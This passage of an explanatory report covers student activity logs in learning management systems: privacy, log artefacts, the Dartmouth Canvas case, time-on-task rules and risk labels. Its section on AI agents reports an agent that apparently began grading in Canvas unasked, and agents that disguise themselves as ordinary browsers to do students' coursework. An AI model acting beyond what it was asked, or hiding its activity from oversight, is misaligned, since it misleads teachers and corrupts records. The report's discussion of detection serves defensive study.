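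Sensors worn on the body have had only modest success in measuring stress. *Digital phenotyping for assessment and prediction of interoception, chronic stress, and self-regulation*, a review of research on wearable and similar devices, includes one study that detected chronic stress with 79 percent accuracy from heart rate, sleep, activity and smoking. Another estimated changes in stress with 69 percent accuracy. A third had an F1 score of 0.43, on a scale from 0 to 1 where a high score means that a model identifies most of the stressed people and raises few false alarms. Login times are a less direct sign of stress than heart rate, so they probably would not do better for an individual.

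### When researchers treat logs as non-sensitive

Research ethics rules often classify data by subject matter. *Understanding Self-Regulated Learning Behavior Among High and Low Dropout Risk Students* (Zhidkikh, Isomöttönen and Taipalus, 2025) examined how students at high and low risk of dropping out worked in an introductory programming course in Finland. For 11 weeks, the learning environment recorded the time of every action taken by 47 of the course's 321 students, and the researchers sorted these actions into 82 types.

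The students received a privacy notice, gave informed consent and could leave the study at any time. Under the university's rules, this was enough without an outside ethics review unless the data fell into a listed sensitive category, such as ethnic origin, political opinions, religious conviction or health information, or the research met another condition, such as a risk of mental harm. Zhidkikh and colleagues concluded that none of these exceptions applied and did not seek a review.

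They followed their university's rules, and nothing suggests that they tried to learn about anyone's health. But the rules are weak because they depend on what data are about at collection, not on what somebody could infer from them later. The Iranian researchers built their indicators of depression from the same kind of data, a list of users, times and events. Whether European law counts an inferred illness as special category data is a separate question.

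The Singapore study shows that a university can apply different rules to two ways of measuring sleep. To use wrist sensors, the researchers needed approval from the university's ethics review board and written consent from each student, and they paid each participant 250 Singapore dollars. Their analysis of logins from 39,458 students was exempt from that board's review because it used existing data without names. A separate learning analytics committee approved it, and the students had agreed to a general policy that allows research use of their data. Some of this difference is justified, since the sensors tracked individuals night by night, which the logins could not do.

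In Chicago, Smarr and Schirmer did not obtain consent, because US rules exempted existing data that no longer identified anyone. Their file still linked each student's code to login times, a timetable, an age and a gender. In other learning logs, a few known times can be enough to single out a student, so the codes may have offered less protection than was assumed in exempting the data.

A university that analyses its own students' data for internal use may not need ethics board review. US rules define research as work designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge, and Borgman explains that a student survey for a university's strategic planning usually does not count because nobody intends to publish it. A system that flags depression to a university's own advisers might also avoid review, although it would affect students more directly than a journal article would. Borgman adds that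 universities quite often decide later that data they gathered for administration are worth publishing.

Researchers disagree about which records are sensitive. *Identifying Students in Need of Psychological Support*, a study of 1,255 students at a Chinese university, used records of attendance, disciplinary penalties and participation in cleaning tasks to look for students who might need psychological help. The students had consented, and the study describes these records as "non-private". But a list of students who may be mentally ill is private, even if the cleaning records used to compile it are not. *Advancing privacy in learning analytics using differential privacy* (Liu, Shakya and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, counts network addresses and active times, along with emotional states, among the more sensitive data that learning analytics now collects.

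### Earlier help and wrong guesses

Such inferences are easiest to justify when nobody needs to know who the students are. Yeo and colleagues found that attendance was about ten percentage points lower at 8:00 lectures than at lectures from 10:00 onwards, and that students with sensors did not wake in time for nearly a third of their 8:00 classes. A university could respond by moving the lectures to a later time, which would help every student in them without judging anyone individually.

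Defenders of individual inference can point out that a weak signal reveals little about a student, and that an unnecessary friendly message does almost no harm. VarastehNezhad and Taghiyareh reject diagnosis, automated labels and punishment. They suggest that several signs together, such as more work at night and repeated last-minute submissions, could prompt a low-key check-in or an invitation to use support services. They would require explicit consent, strong privacy safeguards and the involvement of mental health professionals.

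Many students may welcome the use of learning analytics to support mental health. Freccero, Onwunle and colleagues (2025), in *Students' Perceptions of Learning Analytics for Mental Health Support*, interviewed 15 students from four London universities. The students knew little about learning analytics at first, but once the researchers had explained it, all of them saw some value in using it this way. One thought that a student who had stopped attending because they were unwell might get help sooner if someone emailed to check on them. The sample was small, and everyone in it studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics and had volunteered to talk about mental health, so students in general may be less keen.

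Some of the 15 also doubted that study habits reveal much about a person's state of mind. One observed that some people withdraw from their work when they are struggling, while others work much more. If so, a model that flags only falling activity, or only long nights of work, will miss one of these groups. Others feared that the university would be spying on them, that its messages would sound like accusations, or that low engagement would count against their grades.

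A wrong guess can do harm even though it reveals nothing true. If a system flags a student as possibly depressed because she studies after midnight, when she actually does so because she works during the day, staff may expect less of her or treat her as fragile before she has heard about the flag. To correct the mistake, she may have to tell them about her job, her children or her religion, which she had chosen to keep private. Students the system misses are also at risk, because a busy adviser may assume that anyone without a flag is well. In the invented university, the system would miss 60 of the 200 depressed students.

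Students can get much of the available help without anyone guessing about their health. An adviser can write to a student about two missing assignments and mention the counselling service without recording a guess about why the work is missing.

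## Who and what writes the record

A wrong prediction about a student can also start with an entry that the student did not make. A recorder is any person, device or program whose action creates an entry in a student's record. Teachers enter grades, classmates reply to posts, and software adds log entries even when no one is using the computer.

| Recorder | What it writes | Reason | Typical error | Who could correct it |
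|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | Essays, quiz answers, posts, messages | To take the course | Uploads the wrong file | The student, before the deadline |
| Classmates | Replies, peer marks, shared group work | To discuss and assess | Credit a group member who did nothing | The classmate or the teacher |
| Teachers | Grades, comments, deadlines, course settings | To teach and assess | Enter a mark for the wrong student | The teacher or the exams office |
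| Advisers and administrators | Enrolments, extra quiz time, notes of meetings | To support students and run courses | Leave an outdated note in place | The office that entered it |
| Platform | Times, completion ticks, notifications | To run the course and trace faults | Logs an automatic event under a student's name | The local administrator or the developer |
| Student's devices | Requests from open pages and apps | To keep pages up to date | Add activity while the student is away | Staff, if they still have the full log |
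| Connected tools | Homework scores, viewing times | To return results to the course | Send a score to the wrong account | The supplier or the teacher |
| AI agents | Page views, quiz answers, posts | To do coursework for the student | Make the student appear to have worked | The student, who may not want to |

Entries that people write deliberately are the easiest to correct. A teacher can change a mark in a minute. Staff do not normally rewrite an activity log, because a log they could edit would be of little use in a security investigation or an appeal. At best they can add a note that an entry is misleading, and a prediction model would probably not use the note. Students can benefit from a legal right to correct inaccurate data only if they know the entry exists.

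### How Moodle creates an entry, and when it does not

Rotelli and Monreale (2021), in *Making Sense of Moodle Log Data*, worked out which log entries ordinary actions create in Moodle 3.9.4. They examined real logs and, for assignments, also repeated the same steps many times under different settings to see how the entries changed.

A student's click can add one or more events to Moodle's log, but only if it makes the browser ask the university's server for a page or a change.

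Several common actions therefore leave no entry. When a student presses the Back button, the browser shows its saved copy of the page. Some menu links only move to another part of the open page. Clicking "Reply" in a forum and typing happen entirely within the browser, so Moodle records the finished post but not when the student began to write it. Rotelli and Monreale warn that analysts will have less data as more of the software runs on the student's own device.

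Other entries exist but are easy to miss. Moodle files private messages, visits to the student's home page and some views of grades under the whole site rather than under a course. In one example, a student opened the attendance page of course B at 17:33, looked at the home page, did an exercise in course A and returned to course B at 18:05. In the log of course B alone, the student appears to have spent 32 minutes on the attendance page.

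Analysts usually estimate the time a student spends on an activity by subtracting one timestamp from the next. This works only if both entries mark the start of an action. Moodle records a forum view when the student opens the forum, but it records a new post when the student sends it. In the study's example, a user opened a forum at 20:40:13 and posted at 20:45:08. Those nearly five minutes include both reading and writing, and analysts cannot tell from the log how long the user spent on each.

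The number of log entries is also an unreliable measure of what a student did. Rotelli and Monreale followed one student who opened an assignment, uploaded a file, added a comment, replaced the file and confirmed the submission. This took 30 seconds and produced 25 entries, ten of which were "Course module viewed". A predictive feature based on such counts would also partly measure how the teacher built the course. Requiring a final confirmation for submissions adds entries, and splitting a lesson into many pages creates more views than putting the same text on one page.

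Moodle can also mark an activity as complete automatically, for instance when a student opens a file. In other courses, students mark activities as complete themselves, which might show that they are organising their own work. Both cases leave the same entry, and Rotelli and Monreale found no way to tell them apart.

Automatic entries made up a large part of their data. They collected 318,249 records that Moodle had labelled as coming from the web, which is supposed to mean user activity. Of these, 136,446 (43 percent) came from administrators or from scheduled tasks such as emailing people about new forum posts. About 30 percent of the remaining 181,803 were logged in the same second as at least one other event, often because a single click had triggered several.

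Even specialists can be unsure whether a person or the software produced a log entry. Moodle's analytics engine produces entries named "Prediction process started", which Rotelli and Monreale advise analysts to delete as automatic. But one of these entries records a user starting a "notuseful" action on a prediction, and it might come from a member of staff who dismissed the prediction as not useful.

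Analysts can repair some of this, but they cannot recover actions that never reached the server. Rotelli and Monreale recommend exporting the log of every course, labelling each entry with its course, adding the site-wide entries, and removing duplicates and scheduled tasks.

Moodle has since reached version 5, so the number of entries for a given action may have changed. The gaps caused by how browsers work are more likely to remain, unless a university installs software that reports activity from inside the page. Such software now exists, mainly because of AI agents.

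### The Dartmouth medical school case

In 2021 Dartmouth's Geisel School of Medicine accused 17 students of cheating based on entries in Canvas. The students had taken remote exams in a separate program, ExamSoft, which kept them from looking up study materials on the exam device. The school also required them to keep a second device nearby as a backup. The New York Times' *Online Cheating Charges Upend Dartmouth Medical School* (2021) reports that in January a faculty member raised suspicions of cheating. Administrators then worried that students had used the backup device to read course material on Canvas.

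The school's technology staff audited Canvas activity during 18 exams, or more than 3,000 sittings. They looked for activity on a course's home page followed by activity on a page related to an exam question, such as a practice quiz. Dartmouth's senior director of information security, Sean McNamara, said this pattern showed a person reading the content and choosing where to go next. The audit found 38 possible cases. The committee in charge ruled out some because a professor had told students to use Canvas, and in March it accused 17 students.

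The students had another explanation. They often had dozens of Canvas pages open and rarely logged out. An open page can contact the server automatically to stay up to date. *Dartmouth drops cheating charges against med students, apologizes for flawed investigation*, published by FIRE, a free speech group that supported the students, explains that a phone or tablet used for studying could keep doing this while asleep. Each contact could leave an entry showing that the student's account had opened relevant course material. The New York Times analysed the Canvas software and found cases in which it generated activity data when nobody was using the device.

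The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, also reviewed the logs and concluded that automatic syncing could easily have produced them. It noted that many of the entries were for material unrelated to the exam in progress. In one case, a professor told the committee that the pages it was using as evidence contained no information related to the questions.

Coincidences are also likely in an audit of this size. Nobody has published how often background activity produces the suspicious pattern, but if it did so in only one sitting out of a hundred, 3,000 sittings would produce about 30 false cases, close to the 38 that the audit found.

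Canvas records whether a user made a request or the page sent it automatically. According to documents seen by The New York Times, the committee did not give students this information. It also withheld the complete logs, the time spent on each page and the wording of the exam questions. Students said they had less than 48 hours to respond, and some said they had two minutes to make their case in an online hearing.

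The school defended its methods at first. Officials said their analysis had discounted automated activity and that they had hired a legal consulting firm to validate it. The dean, Duane Compton, said accused students had received all the data the charges were based on. He also argued that the committee had shown how careful it was by being willing to drop so many cases.

The committee dismissed seven of the 17 cases, at least one because automated Canvas processes had probably created the data. In April it decided against the other ten students, nine of whom had pleaded guilty. Valley News' *Dartmouth Drops Cheating Charges Against Medical Students* reports that the committee recommended expelling three, while the others faced penalties including suspension, failing a course and repeating a year. Sirey Zhang, who had pleaded guilty, told The New York Times that he had not cheated. He said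 the student affairs office had suggested he would do better if he expressed remorse. Compton denied that the office had advised students who maintained their innocence to plead guilty.

In June, Compton dismissed all remaining charges, citing "new information" from the LMS supplier. *Dartmouth medical school drops online cheating cases against students* (2021) reports that he apologised to the students and said their academic records would not be affected. The school promised in-person exams for the following year. It had already told students to log out of Canvas on all devices before any remote exam.

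Some students may have cheated despite the dismissals. The school said that several had admitted it, although an admission is weak evidence if the student expects a lighter penalty in return. The entries cannot show which students, if any, looked at Canvas during an exam.

Platform suppliers have warned against judging individual students by logs alone. EFF's *What to Do When Schools Use Canvas or Blackboard Logs* (2021) quotes advice from Instructure, which makes Canvas, that data on access to course material should not be used "in isolation for auditing or other high-stakes analysis" of single users. Blackboard told EFF that it did not recommend using such data alone to detect misconduct. Entries that the software generates automatically matter less in an average over thousands of students, because many of the errors will affect everyone similarly. They matter more in an early alert, which,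 like an accusation, concerns one student, though its consequences are usually much milder.

### AI agents in student accounts

A browser agent is an AI system that operates a web browser on someone's behalf. Since 2025, an agent with a student's login has been able to read the course pages, take a quiz and submit an essay.

In one of several demonstrations collected in the University of Missouri System's *AI Agents*, an OpenAI agent signed in to Canvas, looked up what was due, completed a quiz and submitted a short written assignment. The same page repeats a report that Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, logged into Canvas and began grading and writing feedback without being asked. If the report is right, an agent in a teacher's account could write in the records of an entire class. Mills, in *The time to reckon with AI agents in digital learning spaces*, adds that when a teacher asks students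 to discuss a topic with a chatbot, a student could send an agent to have the conversation. Software would then have written both sides of a conversation recorded under the student's name.

Companies have sold agents that do students' coursework. In February 2026 an entrepreneur, Advait Paliwal, launched Einstein, which 404 Media's *What's the Point of School When AI Can Do Your Homework* describes as openly offering to log into Canvas and do a student's classwork. UCLA Faculty Association's *Straws in the Wind Part 272* (2026) quotes an Inside Higher Ed report that Einstein kept working while students slept. Paliwal took down its website after Instructure sent him a cease-and-desist letter, but other agents remained available. In August *智能体成“逃课神器”？* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, summarised a New York Times report that some US students were handing entire online courses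 to agents and spending the time on their phones or on games.

These accounts show that agents can do coursework and that some students use them for it, but not how many. One teacher's notes, *Patterns from My Classes* (2025), offer a little evidence. The teacher saw nothing suspicious in the September quiz logs, but by November several students in each class seemed to be answering implausibly fast and accurately. The teacher reproduced some of the patterns with Comet, and most of the suspected students admitted using AI. The teacher was still not certain what the logs showed and decided not to use them to accuse anyone.

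An LMS records an AI agent's work as the student's. Blackboard's *Responding to the Threat of AI Agents in Pedagogy* (2026) explains that agents use the student's account and password, so most of what they do is indistinguishable from ordinary activity. The company says no supplier of learning software can reliably detect them on its own. California Virtual Campus' *Safeguarding Academic Integrity in the Age of Agentic AI* (2025) adds that agents can present themselves to the platform as a normal browser such as Chrome.

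A Canvas page view would therefore show the student's account and an ordinary-looking browser. The "real user" field would not reveal the agent, because Canvas fills it only when someone uses the platform's own function for acting as another person. The network address might reveal an agent that runs on a company's server, but the same kind of address could also come from a student using a privacy service.

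A student who has stopped studying could therefore have a record of punctual, steady work and receive a low risk score. If an agent works at night, anyone who infers sleep from login times could mistake a student who sleeps well for an insomniac.

### Collecting more data to find the agents

Cursive, a company that sells software for verifying who wrote a piece of work, disputes Blackboard's pessimism. Its *Yes, You Can Detect AI Agents in Your LMS* accepts that standard logs cannot distinguish an agent from a student, or one student from another using the same account, but says that larger logs can. The company makes a Moodle plugin for this purpose, which records thousands of signals per session, including writing behaviour, interaction patterns and browser characteristics, according to Moodle's *Field Notes*. The data stays on the university's own Moodle site.

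Research suggests that agents behave differently from people. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) recorded 1,025 sessions in which Anthropic's Claude operated a Chrome browser. The recordings captured every mouse movement, click, key press and scroll, which an ordinary activity log leaves out. The agent performed ten tasks, such as filling in forms and reading Wikipedia, but none was a university course. *FP-Agent* (2026) also found measurable differences between browsing agents and people. It covered three tasks and a limited range of computers, and it predicts an arms race between agents and those who try to detect them.

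To find the few students who use agents, a university would have to record how all of its students type and move the mouse. That would be a large new collection of personal data, and how a person types may reveal things that page views do not, such as a tremor. Detecting agents this way could also stop working as they learn to imitate people.

Blackboard proposes a method that would need much less data. The maker of an agent would attach a cryptographic signature to every request the agent sends, and the LMS would check the signature and mark the entry as the work of an agent, without anyone having to watch the other students. The method only works if the makers cooperate, and a student who wanted to cheat could choose an agent that does not sign its requests.

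*Early Prediction of AI-Assisted Cheating Risk in Online Exams Through Learning Analytics* (2026) uses LMS activity from the first eight weeks of a course to predict which students might use AI to cheat in the final exam, so that staff can offer support beforehand. If AI agents have already done some of the work in those eight weeks, the predictions will be based partly on the agents' activity.

The platforms are also adding their own AI. Instructure has announced a Canvas feature called Discussion Insights, which identifies trends in participation, signs of sentiment and students who may need more support, so that teachers do not have to read every post. These assessments are written by the software rather than the student, and it could mistake a dry joke for despair.

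### What connected tools add

Much of the remaining data comes from other companies. A university can connect outside tools to its LMS through a standard called Learning Tools Interoperability (LTI). When a student follows a link to a publisher's homework site, the LMS sends the site identifiers for the user and course, sometimes with the student's name and email address. The site can later send a score back to the gradebook while keeping a more detailed record.

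*Higher Ed's AI Integration Overhyped, New Data Shows* (Palmer, 2026) reports Instructure's analysis of the tools that 19.5 million US higher education users accessed through LTI between September 2025 and April 2026. The publisher McGraw Hill reached 11.4 million of them, or 58 percent. Watermark's tool for course evaluations and surveys reached 10.6 million, Zoom 9.1 million, and the video services Kaltura and Panopto more than 8 million each. Google's Gemini, the most widely used dedicated AI tool, reached 87,788. This figure does not measure students' overall AI use, because a student who opens a chatbot in another tab does not go through LTI.

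Each tool counts activity differently. One video service might mark a video as watched when it has played to the end in a background tab, while another might require the student to click. Once the results are in the same table, an analyst may not know that "watched" means two different things.

### Joining the records

To combine records from different recorders, a university needs a common identifier, usually a student number or an account code. A program matches rows across the sources by this identifier and joins them. Here is an invented result for one student.

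| Source | Entry for student 4821 |
|---|---|
| LMS | Last login 12 days ago |
| Publisher's homework site | Four exercises completed this week |
| Attendance list | Present at both seminars |
| Adviser's notes | Father in hospital; may miss deadlines |

The LMS alone suggests the student has disappeared. The homework site and attendance list show the student is still working, presumably through a saved link to the exercises. This is the best argument for joining records. Campus Technology's *Fragmented Data Is Quietly Undermining Student Success and Cybersecurity Hygiene* (2026), an opinion article, argues that combining logins, attendance, Wi-Fi connections and other data can help universities find struggling students before they disengage.

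The joined row also contains a fact about the father's health, which the adviser needs but a seminar teacher probably does not. If a clerk has attached an adviser's note about another student to number 4821, every system that imports the row will repeat the error, and a correction in the original file may not reach the copies.

Candia, Maldonado-Trapp and colleagues (2022), in *Disadvantaged students increase their academic performance through collective intelligence exposure*, combined Canvas data with university records for 7,528 undergraduates at a large Chilean university. The Canvas data showed how many forum posts each student had written and read. The university records gave each student's sex, age, school grades, secondary school and home district, and the researchers used the last two as proxies for income and cultural background. They found that taking part in discussions was associated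 with higher grades, especially among students who had done poorly at school.

Some of the researchers' measures of a student depend on what other people do. The researchers linked students, teachers and teaching assistants who had taken part in the same forum threads, then calculated how central each student was in the resulting network. In a simple version of this network, a student who posts in a thread that nobody else joins has no link from it, but would gain one without doing anything more if a classmate replied. If that classmate later withdrew from the study and had the reply removed, the link would disappear.

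### Other people in a student's record

A student's file therefore contains the words and judgements of people who may never have thought of themselves as its subjects. It includes a classmate's harsh peer review, a teacher's comment and both sides of every conversation. A single entry in Moodle's log can also name two people and so concern them both. In Rotelli and Monreale's examples, one entry shows that user 59 looked at user 46's profile, and the next shows that user 59 opened a list of everything user 46 had posted in the course. User 59 may have been looking for a project partner or paying user 46 unwanted attention.

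A message can contain sensitive information about someone who neither wrote nor received it. Suppose a student writes to a tutor that a member of their project group has contributed nothing because he is drinking again. The message is in the writer's account, but its most sensitive information is about the other student, who may not know the message exists and so may be unable to dispute it. The writer's consent to share their messages with researchers does not cover the other student.

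The same problem arises when students ask for their own data. A student who requests a copy of a forum discussion needs the other posts to make sense of it, but the classmates who wrote them may have expected only people in the course to read them. Removing the classmates' names may not help much, since the student can probably remember who said what.

### When several recorders correct one another

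Drawing the record from many sources also protects against errors that would go uncorrected with only one. At Dartmouth, people corrected some of the errors using knowledge that was not in the log. One professor had told students to use Canvas, and another could see that the supposed evidence was unrelated to the exam questions.

The protection depends on the sources being wrong for different reasons. Suppose an LMS wrongly shows a present student as inactive 10 percent of the time, and an attendance system wrongly marks the student absent equally often. If the errors are independent, both systems will be wrong together only 1 percent of the time (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). If both systems depend on the student's phone, a flat battery can cause both errors at once, and the systems may be wrong together up to 10 percent of the time.

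Many sources that seem separate are copies of one another. A gradebook, a transcript and an adviser's dashboard may all show the same failing mark because two of them imported it from the third. In that case, an adviser who checks the transcript to confirm the dashboard learns nothing new. The adviser could better test the mark by asking the student or the teacher who marked the work.

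## How records gain a new meaning on the way to a risk score

An accurate record from the right student can still mislead the adviser who acts on it. Analysts and software turn a click into a risk score in several steps, each replacing the record with something broader. Every step relies on an assumption and leaves out some of what the student was doing.

Suppose a student opens a reading in the LMS at 14:00 on a Tuesday. The table traces the log entry from this invented example through to an adviser's email.

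| Step | What the record becomes | What the university assumes | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Opened the reading at 14:00 | The student made the click | Why she opened it |
| Feature | 30 minutes online this week | She was studying between clicks | Whether she read it, printed it or went to lunch |
| Proxy | Low engagement | Time in the LMS reflects effort | Books, study groups and work in other tools |
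| Outcome label | Similar to past students who failed | They failed for reasons that apply to her | Why they failed, and how narrowly |
| Score | 64 percent | Her course resembles the earlier ones | How uncertain the estimate is |
| Category | At risk | Everyone above the threshold needs the same response | The difference between a score of 61 and one of 99 |
| Action | An adviser writes to her | She needs to hear from the university | All of the above, unless the adviser can look it up |

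Unlike the other steps, the outcome label is about earlier students, whose results were used to train the model, because nobody knows yet whether the current student will fail.

### Two clicks 50 minutes apart

Time on task is the time a student spends on a learning activity. Analysts usually estimate it from the gap between one log entry and the next. If a student opens a page at 14:00 and her next entry is a new login at 14:50, she may have read for 50 minutes, or she may have closed the page at once.

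Kovanović, Gašević and colleagues (2015), in *Does Time-on-task Estimation Matter?*, compared 15 rules for handling such gaps. Five of them would give these results:

| Rule | Time counted |
|---|---|
| Count the whole gap | 50 minutes |
| Count no more than 30 minutes of any gap | 30 minutes |
| Count no more than 10 minutes of any gap | 10 minutes |
| Use the student's own average for this kind of page | 4 minutes, if that is her average |
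| Count nothing for the last action before a new login | 0 minutes |

Each of these rules is reasonable. If the student downloaded the reading and studied it until 14:50, the first rule is exactly right and the last is wrong by 50 minutes, but the reverse is true if she went to lunch.

To find out how much the choice of rule matters, the researchers applied all 15 rules to the same Moodle logs. The logs held about 167,000 entries from 81 students who had completed an online master's course in software engineering at a Canadian university. Under each rule, the researchers added up the time each student had spent on five activities, such as viewing assignments and writing forum posts. They then used linear regression to measure R², the share of the variation in grades that the five totals accounted for.

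When the researchers counted every gap between clicks in full, R² for the final grade was 0.06, about what five columns of random numbers would produce on average in a group of 81 (5 ÷ 80). With the same students, clicks and grades, R² rose to 0.28 when they replaced every gap of more than 10 minutes, and the duration of the last action before each login, with the student's own average. Depending on how they treated the gaps, analysts could therefore conclude that time online had nothing to do with the final grade or that it accounted for more than a quarter of the variation.

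The rule could even reverse the apparent effect of an activity. With a 30-minute cap, students who spent longer on course resources had slightly higher final grades, though this could easily have been chance. Under the rule that fitted best, they had clearly lower grades, and the result was statistically significant. Depending on which analysis an adviser relied on, they might tell a student to spend more time on the readings or worry about a student who already did.

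Fit alone cannot show which rule to use. The rule that best fitted the final grade was one of the worst for an assignment on journal readings, where its R² was 0.05 and the best rule's was 0.17. Kovanović and colleagues had no observations of what the students were doing, so they could not tell whether a better fit meant a more accurate estimate. With 15 rules and only 81 students, some rules will also fit well by luck.

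The choice mattered less in a second dataset, from 4,049 students in nine first-year courses at an Australian university. These courses combined classroom teaching with Moodle. The difference between the best and worst R² averaged 0.05, compared with 0.15 across the five outcomes studied in the online course, mainly because the Australian models also used counts, such as the number of pieces of work a student had submitted, which do not depend on any rule about gaps. In the communication, computing and economics courses, the rule made almost no difference to the fit. In one biology course, R² still ranged from 0.15 to 0.26 depending on the rule, and in every course the rule changed which individual features appeared to matter.

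Other researchers have used very different limits on how long a student can be inactive before a session ends. Zhidkikh and colleagues used 25 minutes and noted that there is no set rule for choosing the limit. Schwerter and colleagues used 90 minutes. VarastehNezhad and Taghiyareh, who looked for signs of depression in Moodle logs, tried limits from two to ten hours and chose eight, largely because it gave the most stable number of sessions. A 50-minute gap therefore ends a session in the first study but not in the other two.

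A much smaller change in the limit can also matter. *WeBWorK log files as a rich source of data* (2020) found that moving the limit by half an hour in an online homework system changed the average estimated time by about 25 percent. A student with an estimated four hours of homework could have had three or five under a slightly different limit. *Fine-Grained Versus Coarse-Grained Data for Estimating Time-on-Task in Learning Programming* suggests that such choices may partly explain why studies contradict one another. Readers often cannot check this because many of the papers Kovanović and colleagues reviewed did not report how they calculated time.

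### From minutes to engagement

The university can then use the number of minutes as a proxy for engagement. This adds a second assumption, because even a perfect record of time on a page would not show whether the student was paying attention.

*Are You Still There* tested the first assumption by comparing students' LMS logs with screen recordings that showed how long the LMS was visible. The common ways of estimating online time were not accurate for these students. Adjusted methods were more accurate for individual students, but a university would need to record every student's screen to make such adjustments for everyone, and the recordings would reveal far more than the logs.

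The second assumption is also doubtful. Kovanović and colleagues describe a laboratory study in which 58 people studied for three hours under observation. They were distracted 35 times on average, for a total of 25 minutes. Students may well be more distracted at home, with nobody watching. But time away from the LMS is not necessarily wasted, since a student may be reading a printed chapter or working with friends.

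The best recent evidence for time estimates comes from *Beyond Time on Task* (Sargent, Hilliger and Baier, 2026), which analysed Canvas page views from 784 students in 14 engineering courses in Chile. It treated a session as over after 30 minutes without activity. Students also reported each week how many hours they had spent on each course. Estimated and reported hours, averaged for each course and week, had a correlation of 0.63. The number of sessions, a cruder measure, correlated more strongly with reported hours, at 0.71.

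A department could reasonably use such data to find the weeks when a course demands too much. The study gives much weaker support for judging an individual student by her recorded minutes. On average, only 35 percent of a course's students answered the survey, so the researchers compared averages and did not match each student's log with that student's answers. They also note that both measures cover elapsed time, which can include breaks and distractions.

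In the Chilean study, the meaning of LMS data also depended on the course. The researchers dropped two of their original 16 courses because the teaching gave students little reason to use the LMS. In such courses, low LMS use reflects the lecturer's choices and shouldn't be read as a lack of student effort. Among the remaining 14, courses whose students spent more time on Canvas quizzes tended to have students who reported working fewer hours.

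### When a count gets a psychological name

Some features have names that imply a more specific state of mind than "engagement" does. *Beyond Grades* (Anido-Rifón and co-authors, 2026), a July preprint since published in *Applied Sciences*, predicts a "procrastination rate" for students at the University of Colima in Mexico. The study used 4,230 records, each covering one student in one course, with 26 features from the university's LMS and its online assessment platform. During the semester, the model predicts this rate along with assignment performance, missing assignments, exam performance and exam accuracy.

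Psychologists do not count all late work as procrastination. Izourane and colleagues (2026) define it as voluntarily postponing something one intended to do despite expecting harm from the delay. The time of a submission does not show whether a student meant to start earlier, was free to do so, or expected to be worse off for waiting, all of which this definition requires. A nurse who works shifts has not procrastinated if she planned from the start to write her essay on the last evening and hands it in ten minutes before the deadline. A classmate who submits the same essay three days early may have written it to avoid a harder assignment.

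The Colima researchers have a good reason for predicting several indicators. They argue that a single risk score oversimplifies how students learn, and an adviser can do more with "three assignments missing" than with "62 percent". They also want to help students during the semester rather than explain their failure afterwards. An indicator's name can be convenient shorthand among researchers who know how they calculated the number.

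The name can mislead someone who does not know what was measured. An adviser who reads that a student submits work late will probably wonder why, whereas reading that the student procrastinates gives the adviser an explanation that blames the student. Accurate prediction does not justify the name. The Colima model had an R² of 0.98 across its five targets, which shows that it can reproduce the numbers the researchers gave it. The R² would have been the same if they had called the third target "late-work rate".

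Schwerter and colleagues chose more literal names for similar data, such as "time to deadline in days" and "submission on the last day". They grouped these under time management but warned that logs record actions, not the thinking behind them. For example, a student who returns to an exercise she has already solved may be revising or only checking what she had to hand in.

### What counts as failure

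The meaning of a risk score depends on the outcome label the model predicts. Schwerter and colleagues labelled students as at risk if their exam grade was 3.7 or worse on the German scale, where 5.0 is a fail, so the label included students who narrowly passed. Someone who sees "70 percent at risk" on a dashboard will probably read it as a 70 percent chance of failing, but it would mean a 70 percent chance of failing or narrowly passing.

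In ongoing research on 5,094 first-year students at a large US public university, Steadman (2026) uses a stricter label that applies only to students with two or more D or F grades in the first semester. Steadman argues that a simple split between success and failure hides how badly some students are struggling. The label leaves out a student who fails one course and does well in the rest, whereas the German label includes a student who passes logic with a 3.7.

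Both choices are defensible, and each suits a different kind of help. A lecturer planning extra classes may want to include students who narrowly pass, while an adviser with time for only 50 students may want the most serious cases. But if both groups of researchers used the label "at risk" on a dashboard, it would refer to different predictions.

Labels also leave out the reason for a result. A student who failed because of surgery has the same label as one who did not study, and a model trained on both will use whatever patterns their logs share to predict failure. Some students have no label. Kovanović and colleagues included only people who had completed their courses, which was sensible for a study of grades, but a model trained on such data would have no examples of students who left.

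### The same behaviour in another course

Universities often want to reuse a model in next year's course or in a similar one. This works only if the features mean roughly the same thing there. Schwerter and colleagues tested such reuse across three computer science courses, in unusually favourable conditions. The courses ran in the same semester and used the same practice software, two at one university and the third at another nearby.

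For each week, the researchers checked which features their Elastic Net regression had kept in each course. Only three matched in the same week in all three courses:

- how much a student's number of submissions varied, in weeks 5 and 6
- the share of exercise pages on which a student submitted an answer, in week 11
- whether a student had started the work before its last day, also in week 11

The results were more consistent over the whole semester, with the same broad kinds of behaviour recurring in all three courses: working steadily, starting early, spreading the work over several sessions and completing the exercises. It therefore seems reasonable to tell students anywhere that early and regular work is a good sign. A rule such as "fewer than four submissions by week 5" has much less support outside the course it came from.

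Chance may explain some of the mismatch, because the groups were small and many of the features overlap. Students who start early usually also work on more days, so the method might keep one of these features in one course and the other in the next. But the researchers also describe a difference between the universities that a larger sample would not remove.

At the first university, students who completed certain exercises earned bonus points for the exam. At the second, they needed a minimum number of points from such exercises to be allowed to take the exam. The lecturer there reported that students were more likely to stop submitting once they had enough points. A student who stops submitting in week 10 would leave the same gap in the logs at both universities, but she may be giving up at the first and may have already met the requirement at the second.

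The second university also kept its lecture slides and forum on another site, so the researchers had no record of students' clicks on them. If someone filled those gaps with zeros, every student there would appear to have ignored the slides.

The courses also had very different shares of students with poor results. Under the German label, 62 and 56 percent of participants in the two courses at the first university were at risk, compared with 14 percent at the second. When the researchers applied a model from the first university to the second, it consistently overstated the risk, even after they had adjusted the scores, so fewer than 60 percent of the students with a score of 60 percent were actually at risk.

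These problems also arise within a single university. Schwerter and colleagues cite a 2017 comparison of 17 Moodle courses at one institution, in which no single set of LMS features consistently predicted grades. A model trained elsewhere depends on assumptions about how lecturers set deadlines, award points and use the LMS. A university that buys such a model can find out whether those assumptions hold only by testing it on its own courses.

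### Four indicators and a threshold

A university can avoid some of these difficulties by writing a simple rule that staff can understand and explain to students, instead of training a model. But a rule still changes what the records mean, as in the early alert that Varadaraju and Vijayakumar describe.

The system flags students who score at least 60 out of 100 on four indicators: a week without a login, two missing assignments, attendance under 75 percent and an average under 70 percent. Varadaraju and Vijayakumar do not say how much each indicator counts, so suppose again that each is worth 25 points. Here are five invented students:

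| Student | Indicators | Score | Flagged at 60 | Flagged at 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left the university without telling anyone | All four | 100 | Yes | Yes |
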